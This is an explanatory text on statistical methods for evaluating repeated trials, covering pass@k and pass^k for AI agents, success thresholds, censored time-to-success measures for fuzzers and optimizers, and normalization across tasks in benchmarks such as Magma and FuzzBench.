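Researchers have names for the two ways of judging repeated attempts: *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k trials, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k trials succeed. For independent trials on one task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

When k is 1, both are equal to p. The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate these quantities from n trials with s successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased estimator for pass@k, and the agent benchmark τ-bench later introduced pass^k with a matching one:

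pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(s, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Among all possible sets of k different trials from the n that the evaluator ran, the first estimator gives the share with at least one success, and the second gives the share with no failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 trials, and k is 2. The ten trials form 45 pairs. Both trials succeeded in 3 of these pairs, both failed in 21, and exactly one succeeded in the other 21. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 0.53, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.07.

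Putting the observed rate straight into the formulas for known p gives biased estimates. For 3 successes in 10 trials, it gives 0.51 for pass@2, which is too low, and 0.09 for pass^2, which is too high. This is because the same trial can in effect be drawn twice, and a success paired with itself always counts as two successes. The bias grows with k. If p is 0.5 and the evaluator runs five trials, the true pass^5 is 0.03, but this method gives 0.11 on average.

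The unbiased estimators need at least k trials per task. When the number of trials, n, equals k, the estimate of pass^k for a single task can only be 0 or 1, though the average over many tasks can fall in between.

Both also assume that the order of the trials doesn't matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. For example, an agent that has issued a refund faces a different task on its next attempt. Li and colleagues therefore reset the database before every trial.

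Trials can also share conditions that a reset does not change. Suppose an agent always succeeds unless a website is down, which happens one day in five. The chance that five trials all succeed is 33% if they run on five separate days, but 80% if they run on the same day. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when trials share a varying condition, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate to the power k.

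### Equal averages on different suites

The same inequality applies to a suite, where the condition that varies is the task. Suites with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger k, as with the two agents in the earlier example that both averaged 33%.

| Suite | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every task succeeds half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

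An evaluator must therefore estimate pass@k and pass^k on each task and then average across tasks. Applying the formulas to the suite's average success rate instead gives 97% and 3% in both rows. The error is large on real benchmarks, for example with two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on software repairs.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 from the average | pass^5 | pass^5 from the average |
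|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

If the success probability has mean μ and variance τ² across tasks, then pass^2 = μ² + τ² and pass@2 = 2μ − μ² − τ². At a given mean, a wider spread between tasks raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount.

Requiring repeated success can narrow the gap between two systems. On Thinkingbox, where each model had 20 trials per task, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-6 Astra by 65.4% to 58.3% on pass@1. If two successes in a row are required (pass^2), the lead shrinks to about 56% to 55%, because Astra's results vary more between tasks. The pass^2 figures are estimates from the published averages and standard errors.

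Other gaps widen when a system must succeed in all 20 trials. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on pass@1 (66.5% to 57.4%) and by 30 points on pass^20 (47.5% to 17.6%). Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but only 10.9% every time. Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording also changes from trial to trial.

Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on k. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on similar tasks, which raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found that the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant and the difference in pass@20 was close to zero, but the further-trained version had higher estimates of pass^k. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The results fit that conclusion,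 though pass@20 was already 89% before the further training and had little room to rise.

They also compared the versions task by task. The success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90, and they count 164 of the changes as significant. That count is probably too high, because it relies on the textbook interval. With 20 trials per version, a rise from 0 to 4 successes is significant by their test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.11.

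Trials on the same task are not independent evidence of how an entrant would do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave the average a standard error of 0.025, while allowing for differences between tasks gave 0.073. More trials per task would reduce only the error from chance within tasks, which was 0.020.

### An agent that repeats its results

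Some agents vary very little between runs. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. To check repeatability, they ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, changing only the seed. They repeated this in a fast mode, which returns screenshots within milliseconds of an action instead of after two or three seconds. The last column is calculated from their task counts.

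| Mode | Solved in all five runs | In four | In one | In none | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Fast | 40 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 86.8% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

In standard mode, 48 of the 50 tasks had the same outcome every time. Four extra attempts added less than one point to the success rate, compared with 18.5 points for DeepSWE-preview. The agents and tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it shows that an evaluator can't assume that one agent's estimated variability applies to another.

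Five successes in five runs on one task are weak evidence by themselves. The Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 57% to 100%, and an agent with a 90% success rate would succeed five times in a row 59% of the time. The results across all the tasks are much stronger evidence. If the agent had a 90% chance of success on each of the 44 tasks it solved at least once, we would expect it to solve about 26 of them in all five runs, but it solved 42.

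The ranking of the two modes also depends on the measure. Standard mode leads on pass@1 and pass^5, and fast mode leads on pass@5. None of these leads is secure, because the modes differ by only one trial in 250 on pass@1 and one task on pass@5.

A success rate counts runs with the same outcome equally, even if they behaved differently. In one spreadsheet task, all five standard runs cleaned up a column of film titles correctly, but one needed two batches of actions and 40 seconds, while another needed seven batches and 97 seconds.

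### What a threshold costs

When a task produces a score instead of a success or failure, the evaluator has to choose a threshold for success, and the success rate does not reflect how far a failed trial fell short. The six OSWorld tasks that Astra never solved in standard mode earned about 30% partial credit on average, none of which is included in pass@1.

AlgoPerf is a benchmark that measures how quickly algorithms for training neural networks reach a performance target on each of nine tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report results for 13 entries, each of which had to use the same settings on every task. An entry that misses a target within the time budget gets no credit for that task, however close it came. To see how much this rule affected the ranking, they eased every target by the same percentage. The PyTorch version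 of the Muon algorithm rose from 6th place to 1st when they eased the targets by 12%.

Their full results for a 10% easing show why places change.

| Entry | Targets reached, standard | Targets reached, eased 10% | Rank, standard | Rank, eased 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, AdamW equivalent (PyTorch) | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
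| Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 7 | 12 | 2 |

AdEMAMix, which had narrowly missed several targets, gained four tasks and ten places. A different entry came first at each of 0%, 10% and 12%. The scores changed less than the ranks, and at 10% only 0.025 separated second place from fourth.

Kasimbeg and colleagues caution that easing every target by the same percentage helps more on some tasks than on others, because some targets lie much closer to the best level that training can reach. With a 10% easing, their baseline algorithm needed only about 5% of its original time to reach the target for predicting clicks on advertisements, but about 75% for language modelling. On the advertising task, 12 of the 13 entries reached the eased target after 3% of the time budget, so the task hardly separated them. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the targets,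 but it can't show that Muon would win if all the targets were made slightly and equally easier.

### What a threshold makes comparable

The main argument for thresholds is that scores on different tasks can't be compared directly. AlgoPerf measures image classification by error rate, translation by BLEU score, speech recognition by word error rate and language modelling by perplexity. An average of these numbers would be meaningless, and a 10% change in one is not equivalent to a 10% change in another. With a target for each task, every result can be judged by whether the trained network is good enough, and the time taken to reach the target has the same unit on every task.

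Thresholds also suit tasks where a partly correct result is of little use. On Thinkingbox, an agent passes a task only if every check succeeds, including checks that it changed no unrelated records. Under partial credit, an agent that refunded the right order but also altered another customer's account could still score well.

Success means the same thing across tasks only if the targets are well chosen. On one of AlgoPerf's two image classification tasks, none of the 13 entries reached the standard target, so that task did not help separate them. An evaluator can guard against a poor choice by fixing the targets before seeing any results and then reporting success rates at several levels. Agarwal and colleagues report such rates as a curve showing the share of runs above each score. If two entrants' curves cross, their order depends on the target, and a user can read off the order at the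 level they need.

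## Time to first success when some trials never succeed

A success rate doesn't measure how long success took, so for tasks with a clear goal, evaluators often record the *time to first success*, the time or number of steps a trial takes to first reach its target. Trials that never reach the target have no such time to record. If a trial ran for 24 hours without success, evaluators know only that its time to success is longer than 24 hours. Statisticians call such a trial *censored*.

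An example with two invented fuzzers shows how much the treatment of censored trials matters. Each fuzzer gets ten trials of up to 24 hours to find the same bug.

| Fuzzer | Successful trials | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, at 2, 5, 9 and 12 hours | 6 |
| B | 8, all at 20 hours | 2 |

A is fast when it works, but it usually doesn't. B is slow and fairly dependable.

### Dropping failures or filling them in

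The simplest summary averages the successful trials and ignores the rest. It gives 7 hours for A and 20 for B, so A looks almost three times as fast. This average can improve when an entrant gets worse. If A's 12-hour trial had also failed, A's average would have dropped to 5.3 hours.

Another common choice is to enter the budget as the time of every failed trial. The averages are then 17.2 hours for A and 20.8 for B. A fuzzer that never finds the bug would average 24 hours, almost the same as one that always finds it in the last minute. These averages understate the true time to success, because each failed trial would have needed longer than 24 hours. This probably favors A, which has six failed trials to B's two.

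Both practices are common in research on directed fuzzers, which try to reach a chosen place in a program, such as a recent change, instead of exploring all of it. In *LIBAFLGO* (2025), Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues examined how 12 papers on directed fuzzing handled trials that ran out of time.

| Treatment of timeouts | Papers |
|---|---|
| Excluded | 5 |
| Budget entered as the time | 4 |
| Budget plus one hour entered as the time | 1 |
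| No timeouts | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Of the five papers that filled in a value for failed trials, four averaged the results and the fifth ran each experiment only once. Budgets across the 12 papers ranged from 4 to 200 hours, so the value for a failure depended on how long the researchers were willing to wait.

In these papers, the researchers drop every trial on a task if even one times out, rather than ignoring only the failed trials. Geretto and colleagues consider this sound but extreme, and warn that it may favour techniques that do well on small, fast programs. An entrant can also remove a task from the comparison by failing on it once. The task in the example would be excluded, although A and B clearly behave differently on it.

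### Expected running time

A user whose fuzzer has failed for 24 hours can start it again with fresh random choices. The *expected running time* (ERT) is the average time to success for someone who keeps doing this. Suppose a trial succeeds with probability p, successful trials take S hours on average, and failed ones take U. With probability p, the user needs S hours on average. Otherwise the user loses U hours and is back at the start, with the same expected time still to come. The expected total E therefore satisfies

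E = pS + (1 − p)(U + E),

and solving for E gives

E = S + ((1 − p)/p) × U.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before the first success. A has 1.5 failures per success, so its ERT is 7 + 1.5 × 24 = 43 hours. B has 0.25, so its ERT is 20 + 0.25 × 24 = 26 hours, which now puts it well ahead of A.

There is a quicker way to calculate the same number. With s successes in n trials, the estimate of (1 − p)/p is (n − s)/s. Multiplying this by the average time of the n − s failed trials gives their total time divided by s, and S is the total time of the successful trials divided by s. Adding the two gives

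ERT = total time in all trials / number of successes.

A's ten trials took 172 hours and produced four successes, which gives 43. B's took 208 hours and produced eight, which gives 26.

ERT is a standard measure for black-box optimizers, which can only try points and see the results. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe in *COCO* how a widely used benchmark platform for these optimizers applies it under the name *average runtime*. They measure time in function evaluations, the number of points the optimizer has tried. They prefer time to a target over the value reached within a fixed budget because a ratio of times has a clear meaning, such as one optimizer being seven times faster than another. A function value half as large may be slightly or enormously harder to reach. One run also gives times for many targets, from easy to hard.

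COCO uses about 15 runs per function, each on a slightly different version of the function (for example, with the lowest point moved), and treats these as repeated trials. It simulates restarts to show the range of times a user might face as well as the average. The procedure draws recorded runs at random until it gets a successful one, then adds up the time spent. Repeating this hundreds of times gives a distribution of total times. For A, 40% of the simulated times would be 12 hours or less, half would be 29 hours or less, and the mean would be 43 hours.

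### How ERT depends on the budget

*Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (Schröder, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for ERT that includes the budget. A failed run adds the whole budget to the total time and nothing to the number of successes. If A's six failed trials had run for 48 hours and still found nothing, its ERT would be 79 hours instead of 43, even though the fuzzer was unchanged.

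Whether this is a flaw depends on who chose the stopping point. If the optimizer decides when to give up, ERT should be higher when it gives up late. If the evaluator imposed the limit, the failures may be poor evidence of how the program would behave in practice. Hansen and colleagues caution that with an imposed limit and a success rate below one half, as with A, the simulated times at or beyond the limit are likely to be too pessimistic.

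Tanabe (2021), in *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization*, compared programs that choose an optimizer for each new function. The optimizers stop under different conditions, which can distort a comparison by ERT. Tanabe found a measure called SP1 more reliable for this purpose. SP1 is the average time of the successful trials divided by the success rate. This is equivalent to assuming that failed trials take as long as successful ones on average. SP1 is 17.5 hours for A and 25 for B, so A ranks first. But A could achieve 17.5 hours only if its failed trials stopped after 7 hours on average while the successful ones ran to completion. Two of its four successes came after 7 hours, so the user would need a way to tell which trials to abandon.

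ERT is also imprecise when there are few successes. Hansen and colleagues point out that 4 successes in 15 trials are not significantly different from none in 15 at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10). Yet only the entrant with 4 successes has an ERT, because ERT is undefined when there are no successes to divide by.

### A constant chance of success per hour

The same formula also follows from an assumption that doesn't involve restarts. Suppose that a trial that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of doing so in the next instant, at a rate of λ per hour. The average time to success is then 1/λ. A trial that succeeds at time t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, the probability of the observed results for a given λ. A trial that fails after c hours contributes e^(−λc). For s successes in a total of T hours, the likelihood is

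λ^s × e^(−λT).

Its logarithm is s ln λ − λT, which is highest when s/λ = T. The best estimate of the rate is therefore s/T, and the estimated average time is T/s, which is the ERT.

With this assumption, an evaluator can set a lower bound on the average time to success for an entrant that never succeeded. Ten failed 24-hour trials total 240 hours without success. The probability of no success in that time is e^(−240λ), which is 5% when λ is about 1/80 per hour, so the average time to success is at least 80 hours with 95% confidence.

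If the rate is constant, a trial's chance of succeeding in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already run. Restarting then doesn't change the expected time to success, and the length of the budget doesn't bias the ERT. The assumption clearly fails for B. At a rate of one success per 26 hours, the chance that ten trials would all go 20 hours without success is less than 1 in 2,000. B's ERT is still the correct expected time for a user who restarts every 24 hours, since the first derivation assumed only that the restarts are independent and follow the same stopping rule as the trials.

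### Survival curves

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and the methods they developed for it are called survival analysis. According to PSI AIMS's *Survival Analysis Using R*, the three most common methods in clinical trials are the Kaplan–Meier curve, the log-rank test and the Cox model. Geretto and colleagues recommend all three for fuzzing experiments that measure how long it takes to find a bug.

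A survival curve shows the share of trials that have not yet succeeded at each moment. In fuzzing, a bug "survives" until it is found, so a lower curve is better. The Kaplan–Meier method starts the curve at 1. At each time a success occurs, it multiplies the current value by the share of still-running trials that did not succeed at that moment. The table shows the steps for A.

| Hour | Trials still running | Successes | Curve after this hour |
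|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |

The curve then stays at 0.6 until hour 24, where it ends. B's curve stays at 1 for 20 hours and then drops to 0.2.

When every trial has the same budget, as here, counting the unsuccessful trials gives the same curve. The multiplication matters when trials stop at different times. Suppose that of five trials, one succeeds at 3 hours, a machine crash ends another at 6, a third succeeds at 10, and two run to 24 without success. The curve falls to 0.8 at 3 hours. At 10 hours, one of the three remaining trials succeeds, so the curve falls to 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. Counting the crashed trial as a failure would give 0.6, and leaving it out would give 0.5. The Kaplan–Meier method uses the six hours the crashed trial ran and assumes only that it would have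 continued like the other trials. This is reasonable after a power cut, but not if the fuzzer ran out of memory because its search was going badly.

### Median survival time and restricted mean

The *median survival time* is the time at which the curve first falls to 0.5 or below. It is 20 hours for B and undefined for A, whose curve stays above 0.5. Geretto and colleagues recommend reporting it in tables with a confidence interval, because computing it requires knowing only that a failed trial would have taken longer than the budget to succeed. For the same reason, recording the budget as the time of each failed trial does not distort the median as long as fewer than half of the trials fail.

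On hard tasks, systems often have no median time to first success even when a comparison would be useful. Geretto and colleagues ran five fuzzers for 16 trials each, with 24 hours per trial. On PDF021, a bug in the PDF library poppler, the fuzzer LibHawkeye succeeded in 44% of trials and the others in at most 12%. None of the five has a median time because each succeeded in fewer than half of its trials, although LibHawkeye did much better than the rest.

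The *restricted mean* is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen time, here 24 hours. A's curve is at 1 for 2 hours, 0.9 for 3, 0.8 for 4, 0.7 for 3 and 0.6 for 12, so the area is 2 + 2.7 + 3.2 + 2.1 + 7.2 = 17.2 hours. Entering the budget for failed trials and taking the mean gives the same figure, as it always does when every trial has the same budget. Geretto and colleagues call filling in the budget conceptually incorrect. They are right if the result is presented as the average time to success. The number is valid as the average time a trial runs when it stops at success or at 24 hours, whichever comes first, but it is meaningless unless the time limit is stated with it.

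*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) presents a new way for a fuzzer to choose which input to change next. It reports restricted means with confidence intervals over ten 72-hour trials. It uses a separate symbol for bugs that a fuzzer never found, so readers can distinguish them from bugs with a restricted mean of 72 hours.

### The log-rank test and the hazard ratio

The *log-rank test* checks whether two entrants could have the same survival curve. At each time when a success occurs, it compares each entrant's number of successes with the number expected if every running trial were equally likely to succeed. At hour 2, ten trials of each fuzzer are running, so A's expected share of the one success is 0.5. At hour 20, six of A's trials and ten of B's are running, so A's expected share of the eight successes is 3. Over all five times, A's expected total is 4.83 successes, and its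 observed total is 4. The standard error of the difference is 1.41, which gives p = 0.56.

The log-rank test gives no evidence of a difference, although the two curves look nothing alike. A had more successes than expected early on and fewer later, and the two deviations largely cancel. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the curves, but it works best when one entrant has the higher chance of success throughout. A variant called the Wilcoxon test gives more weight to early times, when more trials are still running. Minitab's help page *kaplan meier estimation method* advises using both tests because they detect different kinds of difference. Here the Wilcoxon test gives no evidence of a difference either (p = 0.74), because when each of A's trials is compared with each of B's, A is faster in 40 of the 100 pairs, B is faster in 48, and both fail in the other 12.

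*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* treats two fuzzers as statistically equivalent on a bug when the log-rank test gives a p-value above 0.05, and marks both as the best if neither is beaten. By that rule, A and B would be equivalent. But a high p-value often means only that ten trials each are too few to show a difference. When the curves cross, the test can also miss a real difference because early and late differences cancel out.

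The *hazard* is the rate of success per unit of time among trials that are still running, and the *hazard ratio* is one entrant's hazard divided by another's. Evaluators usually estimate this ratio with the Cox model, which lets the hazard vary freely over time but assumes that the ratio stays constant. In the example, only A succeeds in the first 12 hours and only B succeeds afterwards. The model still produces a single ratio in B's favour, about 1.35 or 1.9 depending on how the software treats B's eight simultaneous successes, and neither value is accurate for either period.

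When the assumption is roughly true, the hazard ratio can compare two entrants even where the median can't. For PDF021, Geretto and colleagues found that LibAFL, a modern undirected fuzzer, had a hazard 0.23 times that of LibHawkeye. But the model gives no finite estimate if all of one entrant's trials succeed before the other's first success, or if only one entrant ever succeeds. In their comparison of LibAFL with the directed fuzzer Beacon, they could estimate a hazard ratio for only 4 of 40 benchmarks.

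### Penalized averages

Competitions between solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas and similar problems, commonly use a simpler method called *PAR2* (penalized average runtime). It counts each failure as twice the budget and averages all the runtimes. Each failure here counts as 48 hours, so A's PAR2 is (28 + 6 × 48)/10 = 31.6 hours and B's is (160 + 2 × 48)/10 = 25.6 hours.

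PAR2 is defined even for an entrant that never succeeds, which makes it convenient for large suites where every entrant fails on some tasks. But the factor of two is a convention, and the ranking can depend on it. With a factor of 1, the penalized average equals the restricted mean and A leads, but B leads once the factor exceeds 1.375. With a factor of 10, the scores are 146.8 hours for A and 64 hours for B, and almost all of the difference comes from the success rates. Tanabe used a penalty of this size for optimizers that never reached the target, after dividing each ERT by the best ERT on the function.

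Under the constant-rate assumption, a trial that has failed for 24 hours would still need the full average time from that point, so it should count as 24 hours plus that average. The only average consistent with this rule is the ERT. For A, each failure counts as 24 + 43 = 67 hours, and the average over all trials, (28 + 6 × 67)/10, is again 43 hours. For B, each failure counts as 24 + 26 = 50 hours. PAR2 counts each failure as 48 hours for both, which is close to the right value for B but too low for A.

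### Time to a bug in Magma

For the *Magma* benchmark, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put 118 known bugs back into seven real programs. They added code to record when a fuzzer first *reaches* a bug, by running the faulty line, and when it first *triggers* the bug, by meeting the conditions that cause the fault. The time to first success depends heavily on which of these counts as success. On average, every fuzzer reached the bug MAE115 within 15 seconds, but none triggered it in less than 10 hours.

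Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers ten times on each program, for 24 hours and for seven days, and estimated survival curves with the Kaplan–Meier method. Their tables list mean survival times, with 24 hours for a bug that a fuzzer never triggered in the shorter trials. These restricted means can be hard to interpret. The mean for AFL on the bug AAH001 is 22.60 hours, but they reported in the first version of the paper that AFL triggered this bug in only one trial of ten. Nine failures at 24 hours and one success at 10 hours produce exactly this mean. The ERT from the same trials is 226 hours.

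The tables also sort the bugs by difficulty, using the average of these means over the seven fuzzers. JCH209 ranks among the harder bugs, with an average of 20.61 hours, although the fuzzer MOPT-AFL triggered it after 14 minutes on average. The other six fuzzers never triggered it within a day.

Changing the time limit can change the result of a comparison. For the bug AAH024, MOPT-AFL and Honggfuzz are almost level after 24 hours but far apart after seven days.

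| Fuzzer | Restricted mean, 24 hours | Restricted mean, 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| MOPT-AFL | 9.05 hours | 9.05 hours |
| Honggfuzz | 9.27 hours | 52.37 hours |

MOPT-AFL's mean is the same in both columns, which suggests that all its trials succeeded within a day. Honggfuzz's figures would fit a fuzzer that usually finds the bug within a few hours but fails in three trials out of ten. Each failure adds 2.4 hours to the mean of ten trials with a 24-hour limit and 16.8 hours with a seven-day limit. Across the whole benchmark, Hazimeh and colleagues found that Honggfuzz was faster in the 24-hour trials and MOPT-AFL was the most successful over seven days. After the first day, MOPT-AFL triggered 11 additional bugs that Honggfuzz never triggered.

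Magma's automatic reports use a different figure. HexHive, the research group behind the benchmark, describes it as an expected time to trigger each bug, which allows for failed trials and fits an exponential distribution to the times. An exponential distribution makes the constant-rate assumption, and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the ERT. A bug that AFL finds in one trial of ten then looks clearly slower to find than one that takes 22 hours every time, instead of almost as quick. However, many bugs won't satisfy the constant-rate assumption, for example if the fuzzer must first spend hours getting past some obstacle.

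### When the clock starts

All these measures also depend on what counts as part of a trial. A directed fuzzer analyses the whole program while building it, and must usually build it again for each new target. If the trial excludes build time, a technique can look fast because it has moved work into the build. Geretto and colleagues surveyed 12 papers and judged that six used techniques with a significant effect on build time. Only two of those six attempted to evaluate it.

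The table shows how large the effect can be in the team's own measured times for PDF010, another bug in poppler. LibAFLGo and LibHawkeye are directed fuzzers that the team rebuilt on top of LibAFL. The last column is the median minus the build time.

| Fuzzer | Build time | Median time to bug, with build | Without build |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibAFL | 1 min | 15 min | 14 min |
| LibAFLGo | 1 min | 18 min | 17 min |
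| LibHawkeye | 61 min | 68 min | 7 min |

LibHawkeye takes more than four times as long as LibAFL when build time is included. It looks twice as fast on fuzzing time alone, but the confidence intervals for that comparison overlap, so only the first result is reliable. On the cryptography library OpenSSL, Beacon needed 35 to 40 hours to build some targets, longer than the 24-hour budget for the trials.

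None of the directed fuzzers did better overall than plain LibAFL across 40 benchmarks when build times were counted. Geretto and colleagues therefore recommend including build times in every experiment that measures time to a bug, and testing on programs of different sizes. They also say researchers should first make the build process reasonably efficient for every fuzzer, because otherwise slow file handling would count against a prototype.

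This rule is right for someone who tests a new target after every change to a program, but not for someone who builds once and then restarts the fuzzer several times. Adding a two-hour build to each of A's ten trials would raise its ERT by five hours, because the 20 extra hours are divided by four successes. For a user who reuses the build, the ERT should rise by only two hours.

Counting function evaluations, as COCO does, similarly leaves out overhead. It makes results comparable between machines and is reasonable when evaluating a point is by far the slowest step. Hansen and colleagues note that evaluators can usually adjust the counts afterwards if an optimizer's own calculations take up most of the time.

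### Restarting sooner

The total time used to calculate A's ERT of 43 hours includes 144 hours from failed trials. Half of those hours came after hour 12, and A never succeeded that late in a trial. A user who noticed this would restart earlier. Recalculating the ERT from the same trials, as if each had stopped at an earlier hour, shows how much time this saves.

| Restart after | A: successes | A: ERT | B: successes | B: ERT |
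|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 20 | 0 | undefined |
| 5 hours | 2 | 23.5 | 0 | undefined |
| 9 hours | 3 | 26.3 | 0 | undefined |
| 12 hours | 4 | 25 | 0 | undefined |
| 20 hours | 4 | 37 | 8 | 25 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 43 | 8 | 26 |

Restarting A every 12 hours cuts its ERT to 25 hours, slightly better than B's 26. Restarting B after 20 hours also cuts its ERT to 25, so the two are level when each has a suitable restart time. A's figure of 20 hours in the first row depends on a single success. Picking the best row after seeing the results usually gives a figure that is too good, so an evaluator should check it by running new trials with the chosen restart time.

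### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 80% | How likely is success within 24 hours? |
| Mean successful time | 7 | 20 | When a trial succeeds, how long does it take? |
| Restricted mean | 17.2 | 20.8 | How long does a trial run if it stops at success or at 24 hours? |
| Median survival time | undefined | 20 | When have half of the trials succeeded? |
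| PAR2 | 31.6 | 25.6 | What is the average cost if a failure costs 48 hours? |
| ERT | 43 | 26 | How long until success if the user restarts every 24 hours? |

A user with one machine who needs the bug by tomorrow should choose B, which has twice A's success rate. If the deadline is in 12 hours, A is the only choice, because B has never succeeded that early. A is also better for someone with ten machines. At a 40% success rate, ten independent copies of A have a 99% chance of finding the bug within 12 hours, while ten copies of B would probably all still be searching.

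## Dividing by the best result any entrant reached

Medians and ERTs from different tasks are usually on different scales, so an evaluator can't simply average them. One common solution is to divide each result by the best result on its task.

FuzzBench's May 2024 experiment shows the problem with averaging raw coverage across programs. On freetype2, a library for drawing fonts, the fuzzer LibAFL had a median coverage of 11,480 and libFuzzer had 10,037. On jsoncpp, a library for reading a simple data format, LibAFL had 517 and libFuzzer had 525. The jsoncpp results barely affect the average, because even a fuzzer that covered nothing there would fall only 525 behind libFuzzer, just over a third of LibAFL's lead on freetype2. The average weights programs by their size, which nobody chose as a measure of importance. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and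 Simulation* points out that bug counts have the same problem.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers a common way to test learning agents on hundreds of Atari games. Each game has its own scoring scale, and some are harder to learn than others. Ideally, an agent with equal normalized scores on two games would play both equally well, but no simple formula guarantees this.

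### The definition

Let m(a, t) be entrant a's score on task t, for example its median over 20 trials. When higher is better, *best-observed normalization* divides this by the highest score of any entrant b on the task:

normalized score = m(a, t) / max m(b, t).

The best entrant on each task scores 100%. When lower is better, the evaluator can turn the fraction over:

normalized score = min m(b, t) / m(a, t).

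The best entrant again scores 100%, and one that takes twice as long scores 50%.

Researchers who study black-box optimizers often use the inverse ratio. Tanabe defines the *relative ERT* as an optimizer's ERT divided by the best ERT on the same function, so the best optimizer gets 1 and slower ones get more. The fuzzers in the earlier example, with ERTs of 43 and 26 hours, have relative ERTs of 1.65 and 1. Tanabe's penalty for optimizers that never succeeded is ten times the worst relative ERT of any optimizer on any of the 24 test functions, so one very slow success on any function raises the penalty for every failure.

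The two versions agree on any single task but can disagree on average. Here are invented times in minutes for entrants C and D.

| Task | C's time | D's time | Best ÷ time, C and D | Time ÷ best, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 1.00 and 0.33 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 1.00 and 0.33 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 and 1.00 | 10 and 1 |
| Average | | | 0.70 and 0.56 | 4.0 and 2.3 |

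C leads in the first version and D in the second. A very slow result can worsen a score by at most 1 in the first version, but by any amount in the second.

The evaluator faces a similar choice with accuracy. Classifiers that are right 99% and 98% of the time score 100% and 99% if the evaluator divides accuracies, but 100% and 50% if the evaluator divides error rates.

Evaluators divide by the best observed result because they rarely know the best possible one. In fuzzing, for example, covering all the code is infeasible for most real programs (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*).

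### FuzzBench and its two divisors

FuzzBench is a free service that Google opened in March 2020. Researchers submit a fuzzer, and Google runs it and publishes a report. Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *FuzzBench*. By default, each fuzzer gets 20 trials of 23 hours on each of more than 20 open-source programs. Trials last 23 hours so that they can use machines that Google rents out at a fifth of the usual price but for no more than 24 hours at a time. Fuzzers count coverage in different ways, so every 15 minutes FuzzBench saves the inputs each one has kept, and it measures their coverage with a tool that none of the fuzzers uses. The paper's main experiment compared 11 fuzzers on 22 programs and took 111,320 hours of processor time.

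FuzzBench's reports rank fuzzers by average rank and by *average normalized score*. To compute the score, FuzzBench takes each fuzzer's median coverage as a percentage of the highest median on the task, then averages these percentages over tasks. Metzman and colleagues say it is unclear which ranking is better. In their main experiment, Honggfuzz came first by average score, with 97.76 to AFL++'s 96.53, but AFL++ came first by average rank, with 3.68 to Honggfuzz's 4.45.

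The report of 22 May 2024 also has a table with a different divisor, the highest coverage that any single trial of any fuzzer reached. On freetype2, that was 12,718.

| Fuzzer | Median on freetype2 | Share of highest median | Share of highest single trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 11,558 | 100% | 90.9% |
| LibAFL | 11,480 | 99.3% | 90.3% |

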